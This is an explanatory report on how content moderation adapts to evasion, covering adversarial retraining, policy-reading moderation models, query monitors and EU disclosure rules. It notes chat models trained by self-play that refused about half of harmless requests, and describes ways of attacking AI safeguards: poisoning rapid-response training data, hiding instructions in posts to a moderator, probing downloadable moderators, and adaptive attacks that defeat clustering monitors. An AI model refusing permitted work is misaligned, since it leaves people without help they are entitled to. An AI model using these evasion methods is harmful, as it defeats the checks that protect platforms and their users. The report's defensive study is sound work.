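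| Who learns | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The defender looks best in the middle row because the attacks never changed. Most of the drop came within three rounds, after which the defender learned little more from the fixed attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that a chat model trained alone became almost perfectly safe against the attacks in its training, but the improvement did not carry over to different tests.

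Jian and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a fixed set of platform posts made little difference to the rewriting loop in EvoHarmBench. According to *Yuvion LLM*, Alibaba went further with its own moderation model. Its engineers trained Qwen3 models on moderation policies and on both ordinary and disguised violations, then rewarded correct decisions on ambiguous and adversarial cases. The table compares F1 on a fixed test, excluding spam, with the score of an automated rewriting attack, where lower is better.

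| Moderator | Fixed test | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 34.4% |
| Yuvion-8B | 93.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1% | 27.7% |
| Yuvion-32B | 94.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.5% | 22.3% |

The training lowered the attack's score by 18% for the small model and 26% for the large one, much smaller reductions than Peng and colleagues measured on jailbreaks. Yuvion-8B beat GPT-5.4 on the fixed test but did worse under attack, so a platform that used the fixed test to choose between them would pick the model that is easier to evade.

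The benefit also varied by type of content. For the large model, the attack's score fell by more than half on pornography, from 35.3% to 16.8%, but only from 17.5% to 16.7% on abuse. Disguised adverts and pornography may reuse a limited set of tricks, while there are many more ways to insult someone.

The Yuvion Team expects any fixed model to fall behind attackers and plans for continual retraining. An attacker model looks for ways past the current version, other software searches for disguises, and engineers collect new disguises from live traffic. Successful evasions go into the next round of training. *Yuvion VL* (2026) describes a similar process for images, including tricks such as tiny text and altered logos. The Yuvion Team's description of its loop gives no cycle times or results by round, so it doesn't show whether retraining keeps pace with attackers.

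### What retraining does to harmless posts

A classifier that has just learned a new disguise may see it everywhere. Vidgen and colleagues ran their models on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. After training on the first round, the model caught 91% of the hateful sentences but classified only 67% of the harmless ones correctly, which was worse than before retraining. Two rounds later, the figures were 95% and 93%, so more varied examples repaired the damage. (Many HateCheck sentences target weaknesses that annotators had been exploring, which probably raised the final scores.)

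Chat models can overreact in the same way. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, some versions of Llama 3.1 trained by self-play without a hidden reasoning step refused about half of harmless requests.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* compares two kinds of retraining with a repair that requires no training. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, small components that combine information from different words in a text. For the repair, the researchers switched off one head at a time to find those that made attacks succeed, then left the worst two off. The first kind of retraining, data augmentation, adds altered texts to the training set. The second, gradient-based training, makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the numbers that represent each word.

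The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary text and on altered text that the original model had misclassified, so accuracy on the altered text starts at zero. The attack had worked on 33% of the Jigsaw texts, which are comments by Wikipedia users, and 61% of the ToxiGen texts.

| Defence | Jigsaw: ordinary | Jigsaw: altered | ToxiGen: ordinary | ToxiGen: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0% | 86.2% | 0% |
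| Two heads switched off | 93.9% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 29.8% |
| Gradient-based training | 94.9% | 69.0% | 86.9% | 38.7% |
| Data augmentation | 83.6% | 59.1% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

On Jigsaw, augmentation cut accuracy on ordinary comments by 10.9 points for RoBERTa and 6.1 for BERT. Only 7.9% of those comments were toxic. Even if RoBERTa missed all of them after augmentation, it must also have wrongly flagged at least 8.5% of all comments as toxic. On ToxiGen, augmentation didn't reduce accuracy, so a platform can't assume that the next update will affect accuracy as much as the last one did.

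Switching off the two heads was the apparent best option for Jigsaw, lowering the score by only 0.6 points, but the loss grew with the share of toxic comments in the test. It rose from 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic to 36.9 points when 90% were. Those two figures imply that the repaired classifier caught about 41 fewer of every 100 ordinary toxic comments, so the original had relied heavily on the two heads to detect toxicity.

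Most of the altered Jigsaw comments were also harmless, because the researchers attacked 6,817 harmless comments and only 583 toxic ones. A successful attack on a harmless comment gets it wrongly flagged, so a classifier that has become less likely to flag anything will classify those comments correctly again. For Jigsaw, switching off heads therefore mainly corrects false positives and would probably make evasion easier. The RoBERTa test on ToxiGen is more relevant to evasion because nearly half of its altered texts were toxic. Augmentation worked best in that test.

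Gradient-based training was unstable on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's accuracy on altered text fell from 69.0% to 12.4% after one more pass through the training data, and the table shows only the best pass. In Llama Guard 2, switching off a single attention head restored 37.3 points of accuracy on altered text, but the researchers did not measure whether this lowered accuracy on ordinary text.

Yuvion-32B appeared to avoid the trade-off, with a false-positive rate of 0.18% compared with 2.91% for the Qwen3 model it came from, but that test used harmless instructions to a chatbot. On the fixed spam test, its F1 fell from 75.7% to 57.2%. The Yuvion Team attributes all the models' poor spam results to ordinary shopping messages that look like spam. F1 alone doesn't show whether Yuvion-32B flagged more of those messages or missed more spam.

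### Attackers who supply the examples

A filter that learns from attacks also lets attackers influence what it learns. Graham-Cumming had needed a huge number of nonsense messages to weaken his own spam filter. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another spam filter, useless. They also showed that an attacker could stop a victim from receiving particular emails. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) lists this kind of poisoning among the main threats to classifiers, alongside disguised content.

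Rapid response gives attackers a new way to corrupt a filter, because a language model writes most of the training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026), which reports that Anthropic uses rapid response in safeguards for its models, describes jailbreaks with hidden instructions for the model that generates the variants. If that model follows them, the attacker controls part of the training set. Poisoning 1% of the examples could make the filter block up to 100% of harmless requests with a chosen feature, such as a particular subject or keyword. In another attack, the filter missed up to 96% of jailbreaks with a chosen trigger.

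The trigger attack can work even when every label is correct. The attacker arranges for harmful examples to leave out a certain concept, and the filter learns to treat that concept as a sign of safety. Checking the examples one by one would not reveal the problem, because each really is harmful. A reviewer would have to look at what the whole batch has in common.

On a social platform, the easiest way to corrupt a classifier's training data may be the report button, because reviewers' decisions become training labels. If reviewers had accepted the Chinese operators' mass reports against a dissident, the classifier could also have learned to flag similar posts by other people. A platform can limit the damage by capping how many examples come from any one group of accounts and by testing each update on harmless posts that outsiders can't influence. Both checks take time, so they reduce some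 of the speed advantage of automatic retraining.

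## Changing the rule by editing text: moderation models that read a policy

A classifier trained on labelled posts learns a rule only through those examples, so a platform that changes the rule has to label more posts and retrain the classifier. A language model can instead take the written rule as input with each post, so the platform changes the rule by editing the text.

The main public example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of text-only models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Anyone can download, modify and run them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends them for harms that are new or changing quickly, and for platforms with too few examples to train a classifier.

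### From written rule to verdict

The operator supplies a policy and a piece of content. The model writes out its reasoning, which moderators can read, and then gives a verdict in the format the operator chooses, such as a 0 or 1 or the number of the broken rule.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and short examples of borderline cases. Early tests suggested a length of 400–600 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 300–450 English words. Real policies are much longer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Putting several policies into one prompt makes gpt-oss-safeguard slightly less accurate, so Meta would have to condense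 its rules or divide them among dozens of prompts.

OpenAI developed the method for an internal model called Safety Reasoner. When the company launches a product, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it after seeing how people use the product. OpenAI reports that these changes take less time than retraining a classifier, but doesn't give times for either.

### Accuracy with and without training

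OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the models on three tests. In the first, the prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about all of them. The other two tests measure F1 on a moderation dataset from 2022 and on ToxicChat.

| Model | Right on every policy | 2022 dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
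| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before safety training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column are lower than the model's accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI does not say how many policies each prompt had, but if there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten policies, it would mean about 93%.

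The table contains no conventional classifier. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends training one for more complex risks. A later comparison in *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The paper's classifier, Iris, was trained on 14 categories of harm in conversations with chatbots, and it reads no policy and writes no text. On the paper's own test, Iris scored an F1 of 88.8% on users' requests and 89.0% on chatbots' responses. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored more than ten points lower, even with the policy in their prompts. The test was based on the policy that Iris had learned in training, which probably gave it an advantage.

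A trained classifier can do badly on harms outside its main categories. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a test on chatbot output, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 94.2% of privacy violations, while OpenAI's trained omni-moderation classifier caught 46.2%. Those figures leave out false positives, so they don't show which model is more accurate overall.

To test how well models apply a written policy to real posts, Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and found that 27 broke the rules. They gave several general-purpose models Bluesky's policy and more detailed enforcement rules.

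| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (downloadable) | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

Gemini caught about 18 of the 27 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 permitted posts. Bluesky's system caught about three and wrongly flagged none. Gemini's F1 was nearly three times as high, but a platform that deleted every post Gemini flagged would wrongly delete about 15,000 in every million, so Gemini would be more useful for choosing posts for people to review. The recall figures are rough because the sample contained only 27 violations.

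Adding enforcement rules to a policy that only described each category roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But not every safety model responds this way. Llama Guard scored only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and Majumdar and colleagues could not close the gap by giving it the full policy.

Platforms have published less about their own use of models that read a policy. Meta says one AI system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any existing review team had caught. Meta doesn't say whether the system reads the written rules or learned them in training.

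### Four places for a model in moderation

Language models have uses beyond judging posts. Kath and colleagues divide abuse detection into four stages and collect other researchers' results for each.

| Stage | What the language model does | A result from the survey | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Writes or labels training examples | Three models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias, and classifiers trained on them did about as well as ones trained on expert labels | Labels carry the models' biases |
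| Detection | Judges posts, often only the unclear ones | GPT-4 scored an F1 above 0.75 on standard tests | High cost, and verdicts that vary with the prompt |
| Review and appeals | Summarises evidence and drafts explanations | Models struggled to give consistent verdicts but were good at pointing out problematic passages | Fluent explanations can persuade reviewers to accept mistakes |
| Auditing | Searches for weak spots and unfair treatment | One audit tested models' safety filters with 1,266 identity groups | Companies change models without notice, so old results expire |

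Several of these results come from models that much stronger ones have replaced, and some concern related tasks such as media bias. Kath and colleagues expect model-written labels to save weeks of manual work, but they don't measure how long it takes to build a working fix after a new kind of abuse appears.

### A new scam phrase, step by step

Suppose scammers start telling people they have won a prize and must send a "warm-up deposit" to collect it. The phrase and the times below are invented, except for the average of about four days that TikTok's staff took to find a new kind of suspicious video.

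| Step | Retrained classifier | Policy-reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the phrase | 4 days | 4 days |
| Draft the rule | 2 days | 30 minutes |
| Label examples | 5 days | 20 minutes |
| Retrain, or load the new text | 1 day | Seconds |
| Check for false positives | 2 days | 2 days |
| Approve the change | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 15 days | Just over 7 days |

Drafting is quick because someone only has to add a definition and a few examples to the fraud policy. A model can also write the first version. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that starts from a short definition of a harm, researches the harm on the web and drafts a policy.

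The platform has less labelling to do because it needs examples only for testing. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so it could label 1,000 in about 20 minutes. People still have to label some of them independently, because a model tested against its own labels will seem to make no mistakes.

If the policy already bans asking for money to release a prize, the model may recognise the scam under any name. The platform then might not need to notice the phrase, and the adaptation lag is zero. Otherwise, the platform has to spot the pattern first, which took even TikTok's language-model agent most of a day.

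Checking for false positives takes longer than running the new rule on existing posts, because few of them will use the phrase to warn others about the scam. Victims, banks and journalists will post such warnings once the scam spreads. The platform could run the rule for a day or two without acting on the results, then have people read the posts it flagged. To be 95% confident that the rule wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 permitted posts, the platform also needs to test it on about 30,000 of them without a single false positive.

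Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that how quickly a platform can change a prompt depends on writing, evaluation and trials. TikTok's experience supports this, because updating the labelling guide remained the slowest step even when an agent wrote the draft. Staff cuts could slow these steps. According to Harrison Dupré, Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff.

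In this example, editing text halves the lag. If the attacker needs only an hour to find another phrase, they still have a working one more than 99% of the time. The platform would gain more from a rule that describes the trick rather than the phrase, although a rule against advance payments could also catch honest requests for a rental deposit. The rewriting attacks in EvoHarmBench showed that even a well-written rule won't catch every disguise.

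### Paying for the slow model

Running Gemini 3.5 on the 4,000 posts in the Bluesky study's full collection cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents per post. At that price, checking a billion posts a day would cost about $12 million a day. Gemma 4 has no fee per post, but the same work would take about 14,000 copies of the researchers' set-up running around the clock. A large platform would pay less than these prices suggest, but probably still too much to check every post. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power in some of its launches.

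Policy length has a smaller effect on speed. Gemma 4 slowed from about 61 posts a minute with only the category descriptions to 49 with the complete policy.

The usual answer is to send only uncertain posts to the language model. If a fast classifier passed on 1% of the billion posts, the daily bill would fall to about $120,000. OpenAI does this with Safety Reasoner, and sometimes checks content after showing it so that users don't have to wait. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash also stopped using language models for every message. Fast models now handle the obvious messages, and a language model scores the difficult ones.

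This saving creates a problem for the new scam rule, because the fast classifier wasn't trained on the phrase "warm-up deposit" and may pass the posts as harmless, so they never reach the model with the updated policy. The platform would also need a simple rule that sends any post containing the phrase to the language model. That rule can be broad because it doesn't remove anything, but a scammer could avoid it by changing the spelling.

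Another answer is to use the slow model's output to train a fast one. Ovalle and colleagues trained Iris partly on the scores that a larger model gave to about 107,000 unlabelled records. Other models in their comparison used about 2 to 14 times as much computing power per item as Iris.

Iris's scores are also more spread out, which makes its threshold more useful. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched Iris's F1 score on requests, with 88.5%. But when each model could wrongly flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and Iris caught 78.6%. Ovalle and colleagues explain that reasoning models score most items close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to remove false flags also discards many real violations.

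A fast classifier must be retrained every time a rule changes. A platform could pair it with a policy-reading model, which would enforce a new rule from the first day and label examples until the fast classifier has learned it.

### Inconsistent verdicts and inherited bias

Kath and colleagues cite research in which a model judged the same sentence harmful with one prompt and neutral with another. Majumdar and colleagues found more stability when they changed how much of the policy a model received. 95–96% of its verdicts stayed the same, but the verdict still changed for one post in 20 to 25. Models also disagreed with each other about whether some posts were rude or acceptable, and they tended to cite different rules when they did.

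The model's written reasoning is an imperfect check. OpenAI warns that it can include invented content that does not reflect the policy, and a reviewer may still find a fluent explanation convincing. A safer check is to run every edited policy on the same set of human-labelled posts and see which verdicts changed. Such tests have no settled standard. In October 2026, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the public how platforms should test and audit these systems.

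Bias is harder to find when models also supply the labels. Kath and colleagues describe research in which models trained mainly to follow instructions missed abuse, while models trained on human feedback flagged too much. A fast classifier trained on labels from either kind of model would learn the same bias, and a test set labelled by that same model would not reveal it.

Having several models vote removes only the mistakes they don't share. Some of Iris's training labels came from a panel of language models, which agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Disagreement among people probably explains some of the gap. A platform can look for bias by having people label a separate sample and comparing the errors across groups of users.

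### When attackers can download the moderator

Anyone can run gpt-oss-safeguard on their own computer, including people who want to get past it. They can test as many posts as they like and read the model's reasons for flagging each one, so they don't need to train an imperfect copy from thousands of queries, as the attack in HateBench did. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, lists probing of moderation boundaries among the risks of its own release.

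The attacker still lacks the platform's exact policy, and its wording affects the verdicts. Public community guidelines would help them guess it. Some developers may also use a ready-made policy, such as those in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which are formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. If a developer used one unchanged, attackers would have both the model and its instructions. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another open model that reads custom policies, and its developers also released the training data.

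Attackers could also practise hiding instructions to the moderator inside a post. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user's message tried to make the model say something that its higher-priority instructions forbade. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was based on. The larger one resisted 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0%. OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, so it doesn't show how often a post could reverse a moderation verdict. But in a moderation prompt, the policy takes the position that the higher-priority instructions had in the test, and the post takes the position of the user's message.

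A platform can make a downloaded copy of its moderation model less useful to attackers by fine-tuning its own version, keeping its detailed policy private and combining the model with other classifiers. Keeping the model secret would not remove the risk, since rewrites that got past one leading model in EvoHarmBench often got past another. Open models also help defenders, who can test them as freely as attackers can and keep the same version until they choose to change it.

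The platform cannot see an attacker practising on a downloaded model. It can only look for signs of the attacker in the accounts that later submit the finished posts.

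## Detecting the probing itself: query monitoring and account signals

An attacker without a copy of the moderation model has to test posts on the platform, which leaves a record. The synonym attack in HateBench sent hundreds of versions of each text to the detector. Any one version could pass for an ordinary comment, but few people post hundreds of versions of the same text. A platform that stores earlier posts can look for this pattern and stop the attacker before a version gets past the filter.

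### Measuring the distance between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, designed a monitor to catch customers who were copying an image classifier. It works in three steps:

1. When a customer submits an image, the monitor finds the closest image that the same customer sent earlier and that received the same label. It records the distance between the two.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it calculates how closely they follow a bell curve. The result, W, lies between 0 and 1, and 1 is a perfect fit.
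3. If W falls below a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The distances between ordinary images roughly follow a bell curve. The copying attacks of the time made new images by altering old ones in fixed steps, so the same few distances kept recurring.

The researchers tested four attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits and traffic signs. The false-alarm rate is the share of 50-query blocks from simulated ordinary users that set off at least one alarm.

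| Classifier and threshold | False alarms | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 120 and 130 for two attacks, 5,560 for a third |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 430 and 550 for two attacks, 5,020 for a third, and one missed |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 to 440 for three attacks, 5,020 for the fourth |

The last row leaves out one kind of ordinary use, a series of pictures of the same sign taken as a car approaches it. At that threshold, the monitor often wrongly flagged such a series as an attack.

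Three of the attacks began with natural images, and PRADA usually caught them soon after they switched to artificial ones. An attacker with enough natural examples never has to switch, and *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA misses copying attacks of this kind. In HateBench, Shen and colleagues built their copies similarly, using a varied collection of texts rather than small alterations to a few.

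PRADA also works poorly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* reports tests in which it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance.

Even on images, an attacker who knew how PRADA worked could hide by adding dummy queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten dummy queries for each useful one. They also acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could get around PRADA, because it examines each customer's queries separately.

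### Near-duplicates from any account

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of multiple accounts by comparing each new query with earlier queries from all accounts. It rounds off an image's pixel values to remove tiny changes, then divides the image into overlapping strips. It turns each strip into a hash, a code that nobody can feasibly convert back into pixels, and keeps 50 of the hashes. If more than 25 match those of any earlier image, it rejects the new one.

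This method suits attacks that try to evade a classifier by repeatedly making small changes to one image. Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight such attacks on four image collections. It detected all of them, usually within eight queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged under 0.1% of ordinary test images, 0.37% of Flickr photos found with the same search word, and 1.74% of stills from videos.

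In a smaller test on film reviews, Blacklight stopped three attacks that alter individual words, including TextFooler, the most successful method in HateBench. It needed only two queries to detect each attack and wrongly flagged 0.49% of ordinary text. At that rate, a platform with a billion posts a day would wrongly flag 4.9 million of them. The real rate could be higher because people often copy jokes, song lyrics and petitions.

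A language model that rewrites the whole post is harder to detect, because Blacklight matches sequences of words and a thorough rewrite might leave too few in common. Its image results are also out of date. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some known attacks evade it, and that a series of similar innocent pictures, such as stills from a security camera, may trigger a false alarm.

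### Comparing meaning instead of words

Newer monitors convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two paraphrases end up close together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector* uses embeddings to compare a batch of new queries with a batch of past ones known to be ordinary:

discrepancy = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

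Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.3, both within a batch and between batches. The discrepancy between two ordinary batches is then 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. An attacker's queries might have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another but only 0.2 to ordinary ones, which gives a discrepancy of 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5. The monitor flags any batch whose discrepancy is unusually high for ordinary traffic.

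The researchers tested it on 14 combinations of copying attacks and ordinary text, in batches of 1,500 queries.

| Attacker's share of the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

In one test, attackers who chose more ordinary-looking queries lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of their copy fell from 76% to 67%.

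On a large platform, the attacker's share would be far below 5%. The 5,826 queries used to copy a detector in HateBench would make up about 0.0006% of a billion daily posts. The platform would first have to pick out a group of accounts in which the attacker made a substantial share of the posts. Small groups don't help much, because the monitor flagged only 4.8% of 100-query batches in which the attacker had a 10% share.

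One way to form the groups is by content. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that clusters similar requests from different accounts and has a language model read the suspicious clusters. They tested it on hacking tasks that an attacker had split among many accounts on an AI service. With ten ordinary conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81–87% of attacks and refused 2.4–3.1% of ordinary conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% and refused 2.7%.

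When there were a hundred ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the other monitor caught 55%, while each refused about 1.5% of ordinary conversations. Hateful tweets were even rarer in Tonneau and colleagues' audit, and a 1.5% false-positive rate would be too high for a platform that removes content automatically.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, November 2026) tested the same design against programs that repeatedly probe a chatbot's safety classifier and receive only its decision to block or allow each query. The defence cut one program's success rate from 77% to 0% and another's from 80% to 9%, but versions adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time. Results against attackers who don't know about the monitoring are therefore a poor guide to how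 long it will keep working.

### Signals that don't depend on wording

A language model can reword a post in seconds, but rewording doesn't change the account that sends it. Platforms can look at how old an account is, whether it shares an internet address, device or payment card with others, and whether it posts in step with them. None of these signals is strong alone. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a network that is probing the classifier, and the signals are as informative as in this invented example:

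| Evidence so far | How much more common in probing networks | Chance that the account belongs to one |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1% |
| Less than a week old | 10 times | 1% |
| Shares an address with a suspended account | 20 times | 17% |
| Repeatedly posts in the same minute as a dozen others | 50 times | 91% |

Like a Bayesian spam filter, the calculation multiplies the odds and has the weakness of treating each piece of evidence as independent. Thirty pupils who join a platform for a school project would all have new accounts, use the school's connection and post during the same lesson. If another pupil at the school had once lost an account, each of the thirty would score 91%.

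AI companies have used such signals against people trying to copy their chatbots. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic linked other accounts partly through IP addresses and request metadata. A single request could look harmless, but similar ones arrived tens of thousands of times.

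In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a smaller campaign in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google reported that its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It also uses measures that make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. Google did not say which signals exposed the campaign, how many other campaigns it missed or how many ordinary customers it flagged.

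Both cases involve far more queries than an attacker would need to copy a moderation classifier. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, an attacker could make the 5,826 queries from HateBench with nine accounts, which would be much harder to notice than 24,000.

The accounts were also easy to replace. When Anthropic banned one, another took its place. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying traffic with other customers' requests. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, a rare published figure for how fast a large operation can adapt.

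### How monitoring changes the attacker's costs

Account checks can still make probing expensive. Suppose a new account costs $2 and the platform closes each one after 20 test posts. With the query counts from HateBench, getting 1,000 posts past Perspective by testing every version directly would take about 17,000 accounts and cost $34,000. An attacker who trained a copy first would need about 400 accounts and spend $800. (Without the scores that these attacks relied on, the real costs would differ.)

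Closing accounts therefore does the most damage to attackers who test every post on the platform, and it gives serious attackers a reason to train a surrogate classifier. Once they have one, they test drafts on it and send the platform only finished posts, which no longer look like probing.

The rewriting loop in EvoHarmBench would also be hard to spot. It needed about 13 verdicts per post, and an attacker could divide those among several accounts. PRADA would not start its test until an account had sent more than 100 queries. Hijacked accounts, which some of the MrBeast scammers appeared to use, also weaken account age as a signal because they come with years of normal activity.

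### Costs to people who aren't attacking

Ordinary users also reword posts that a filter has blocked, and Twitch has introduced prompts that invite them to reconsider. Suppose a platform blocks a million posts a day, each from a different ordinary user, and one in 100 of those users, or 10,000 people, tries five or more new wordings. If 500 attackers do the same, and the platform suspends anyone after five attempts, about 95% of the suspended accounts would belong to ordinary users.

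People whose posts the classifier has misjudged are the most likely to keep trying. On Twitch, AutoMod blocked most of the harmless sentences that contained certain phrases about minorities. If the platform also monitored for repeated attempts, someone describing their own identity could lose their account as well as their message. Grouping posts by meaning creates a similar risk because, as Sabolić and colleagues point out, a monitor that blocks a cluster also refuses innocent requests that fall into it.

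Outside auditors resemble attackers even more closely. Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts that Shukla and colleagues used to test AutoMod. Better monitoring would make such audits harder unless platforms gave researchers another way to test their filters.

Monitoring also requires a platform to keep records of what people tried to post, including what it blocked, and to link accounts that their owners may want to keep separate. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek using request metadata. On a social platform, the same technique could identify an anonymous whistleblower. People hiding from a hostile government may share internet addresses with spammers, because both use services that conceal their location. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, so one company's mistake could affect a person elsewhere.

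A monitor's design makes some difference to privacy. Blacklight can store its codes without keeping the original images, and the codes for a million queries take up only about 2 GB. A monitor that uses a language model to read clusters of suspicious posts must keep the text of those posts.

Li and colleagues chose to reject suspicious queries without banning the account, so that a false alarm would block only one of an innocent user's queries. A platform could also delay its verdicts on posts from suspicious accounts. A ten-minute delay would annoy a person with one post to publish, but an attacker who needed 5,826 verdicts and used nine accounts, each submitting one post at a time, would have to wait four and a half days.

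## The European duty to explain removals

The European Union's Digital Services Act usually requires a platform to explain why it restricted a post, even if the platform suspects the user of probing its classifier and would prefer to stay silent. Nearly every user has a right to this explanation, including those who plan to reword the post and try again.

### What platforms must disclose

Article 17 of the law, in the Council of the European Union's 2022 text, applies to any service that stores content for its users. The service must give users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, stops paying them for it or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks its rules. The table shows what the statement must contain, using the post about the ethnic minority as an example.

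| Required information | Example | What an evader learns |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Removed throughout the EU | The post failed |
| The facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post | The platform found it without a report | The platform's own checks caught it |
| Any use of automated means to find the post or decide | A classifier found it and a program removed it | The classifier, not a person, blocked it |
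| The law or platform rule, and why the post breaks it | It breaks the hate speech rule by calling for an ethnic group to leave | What to disguise |
| Ways to contest the decision | Internal complaint, dispute body or court | How to get a second verdict |

The list does not include a score, a threshold or a highlighted phrase, but the explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark for this, so platforms choose the level of detail.

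Article 15 requires all but small companies to report at least once a year on their moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down accuracy by language. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026.

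### The exception for spam

Article 17 does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Recital 55, an explanatory note in the law's introduction, describes this as content spread by intentionally manipulating the service, for instance with bots or fake accounts.

The MrBeast posts on Threads would probably qualify for the exemption. Hate speech would not, because it isn't commercial, and neither would most political influence campaigns. Rewording each spam post with a language model probably wouldn't make Article 17 apply, since the recital refers to fake accounts and bots, not to identical text.

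For content covered by the exception, a platform doesn't have to name the rule, explain the decision or reveal that it has acted. It can still hide suspected phishers' messages from everyone but the sender, as Facebook did in 2011. Under the recital, this "shadow banning" counts as a restriction of visibility. For any other content, the platform must explain a restriction no later than the date it starts.

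The exception also affects innocent people, because the platform decides what counts as spam before anyone can object. A small shop that a classifier mistakes for a spammer may never find out why its posts have no viewers. The law gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, starting from the day the platform informs them of its decision. This is little help to a shop that is never informed, though the shop can still go to court.

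Article 17 allows platforms to withhold their reasons for removing spam, but scammers who buy adverts may find those reasons in a public archive. Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep this archive and, when they remove an advert for breaking the law or their rules, to include the reasons. The article's wording makes no exception for spam.

### What platforms write

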